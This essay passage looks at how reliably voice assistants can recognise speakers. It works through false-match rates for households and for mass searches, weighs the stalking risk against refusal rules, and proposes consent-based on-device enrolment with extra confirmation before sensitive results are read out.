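False matches become more likely as a voice is compared with more people. The trained model of Li and colleagues has an EER of 4.37%. At the threshold that gives this rate, a visitor to a home with three enrolled users would pass as one of them about 12.5% of the time, if the errors are independent, and a search through 10,000 strangers would produce about 437 false matches. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the household figure drops to 0.3%, but the search still produces about ten false matches.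 An assistant could therefore serve a family well without being able to name a stranger reliably. However, a list of ten names may still be enough for a stalker, especially if other clues can narrow it down.

Accurate specialist networks for identifying speakers are already free to download, so withholding the ability from assistants would mainly stop people without technical skills from using it through a product they already have. Refusal rules such as OpenAI's try to do this without removing whatever ability the model has to recognise voices.

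A narrower design would compare voices only with those of people who have agreed to enrol, keep their samples on the device, and treat everyone else as unknown. Guests would lose some convenience, because the assistant couldn't remember a secret for one guest alone without storing a voice sample from someone who never enrolled. A matching voice may be enough to choose a playlist, but because synthetic copies can also match, the assistant should ask for a code or a confirmation on the owner's phone before reading out medical results.
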